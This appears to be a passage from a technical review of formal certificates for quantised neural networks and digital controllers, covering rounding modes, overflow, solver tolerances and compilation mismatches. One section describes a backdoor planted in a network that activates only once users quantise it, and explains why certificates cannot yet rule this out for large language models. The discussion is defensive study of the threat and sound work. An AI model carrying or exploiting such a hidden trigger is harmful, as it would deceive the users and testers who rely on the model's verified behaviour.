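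Their second theorem allows perturbations such as time delays and unmodelled dynamics, if quadratic constraints describe them. One could treat a certified output error as another perturbation. This would be useful when the original controller already has a stability proof. Otherwise it may be simpler to analyse the replacement directly. The predictive-control paper cites a 2018 result by Hertneck and colleagues that bounds of this kind imply stability, but leaves deriving closed-loop certificates from its own bounds to future work.

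A sound stability proof has to allow for rounding both inside the controller and in the model of the machine, whose equations are stored with finite precision. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) distinguishes these two errors.

### Networks that misbehave only after quantisation

Many full-precision networks have the same quantised copy. With Δ = 0.25 and rounding to nearest, weights of 0.63 and 0.87 both become 0.75. Tests of the original therefore don't establish how the copy behaves. A malicious publisher could exploit this by releasing a network that passes its tests but has a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular trigger, that becomes active once a user quantises the network.

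Zhang, Chen and colleagues list new backdoors among the risks of quantisation, and Quadapter can choose bit widths that provably keep small networks backdoor-free. An output-difference certificate could also rule out a backdoor that exists only in the copy. If the original's lead is above 2τ throughout a region, no trigger in that region can change the copy's decision.

However, the region has to include the trigger. A proof for images within three grey levels of a test image doesn't cover a bright patch in one corner. The NeuroDiff test that let 24 pixels take any value comes closer, but a trigger could use other pixels. A comparison with the original also can't reveal a backdoor that both networks share.

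Worst-case certificates can't yet rule out this threat for language models. The CIFAR-10 network in SimCert's worst-case comparison has five layers of 2,048 neurons and about 23 million weights, and is among the largest in work on pairs of networks. The language models that Lazem and Teahan tested have 7 to 72 billion parameters, roughly 300 to 3,000 times as many. They also contain attention layers, which multiply hidden values by each other, and the set of all possible prompts is very different from a small box around one input.

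Statistical certificates scale further but offer little protection here, because an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in the stated distribution.

### What to check before relying on a certificate

The word "quantised" covers different arithmetic in different tools, so the first thing to compare is the tool's model and the actual device.

| Method | Parameters | Input | Hidden values |
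|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Drummond and Duncan | rounded | rounded | exact |
| CEG4N | rounded | not rounded | floating point |
| Quadapter | rounded | not rounded | exact |
| CoMPAQt | weights rounded, biases exact | rounded and clamped | rounded and clamped |
| QEBVerif | rounded and clamped | integers only | rounded and clamped |

A proof that treats hidden values as exact can be invalid for a device that rounds them. Soltanalian describes a network that adds 1/D to its state D times and should end at 1. If the device rounds the state to the nearest multiple of Δ after every step, and 1/D is less than Δ/2, rounding removes each update and the state stays at zero, an error of 1 that the proof does not account for.

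The rounding mode also matters, because a constraint for truncation toward zero can give a false bound on a chip that rounds down. Some chips also round inside a neuron's weighted sum. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) bounds that error for each neuron, including the error from additions and multiplications.

*Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) describes choosing a number format as balancing range, precision and the risk of overflow. When a result is too large, some hardware clamps it and some lets it wrap round to the other end of the range. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 100 + 50 becomes 127 with clamping and −106 with wrapping, so a proof for one doesn't hold for the other.

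The register that accumulates a weighted sum needs a separate overflow check. The product of an unsigned 8-bit pixel and a signed 8-bit weight can reach 255 × 128 = 32,640 in magnitude. The sum over 784 pixels can reach about 25.6 million, so a signed register needs at least 26 bits to rule out overflow for every image and every choice of weights.

Proofs usually treat the original network as if it used real numbers, but it runs in floating-point arithmetic too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while a different order gives 1. Such errors are usually much smaller than Δ, but near a rounding threshold even a tiny error can move the quantised value by a whole step. An engineer can bound the floating-point error separately and add that bound to the certificate.

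A semidefinite certificate needs a final check in exact or interval arithmetic. Many mixed-integer programs, including Quadapter's, switch constraints on and off by multiplying a yes/no variable by a large number M. If M is smaller than a value that a neuron can reach, the program leaves out some of the network's real behaviour and may prove a false bound. If M is too large, the solver's tolerance can produce a false counterexample. For example, if M is a million and the solver accepts 0.000001 as zero, an inactive neuron can appear to output 1.

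Compilation can change the order of operations, and in ProCerDCL's tests even the batch size changed some decisions. A proof about the exported weights therefore may not apply to the program on the device. For pure integer arithmetic, the engineer can run the verified model and the compiled program on the same inputs and require identical integers. A single mismatch shows that the certificate describes a different program, though matching results don't prove that the two always agree.

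The iris example shows that a copy can pass verification and still lose accuracy on ordinary data. If the certified region is a box, the device can test each input with two comparisons per coordinate and run the original network when the input lies outside. The share of real inputs that fall inside the region is worth measuring before deployment, because if most fall outside, the device will usually run the original.

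### Evidence from practice

The published experiments concern research problems. Drummond and colleagues used only academic examples in 2021, partly because semidefinite solvers scale poorly, and the 2022 paper on predictive control leaves control systems used in practice to future work. The experiments with CEG4N and CoMPAQt used standard datasets and ACAS Xu networks, and those with Quadapter used two sets of small images. CoMPAQt comes closest to a working component, because its certificate determines which network runs on each input, but its flight-path results come from a case study, not an aircraft.
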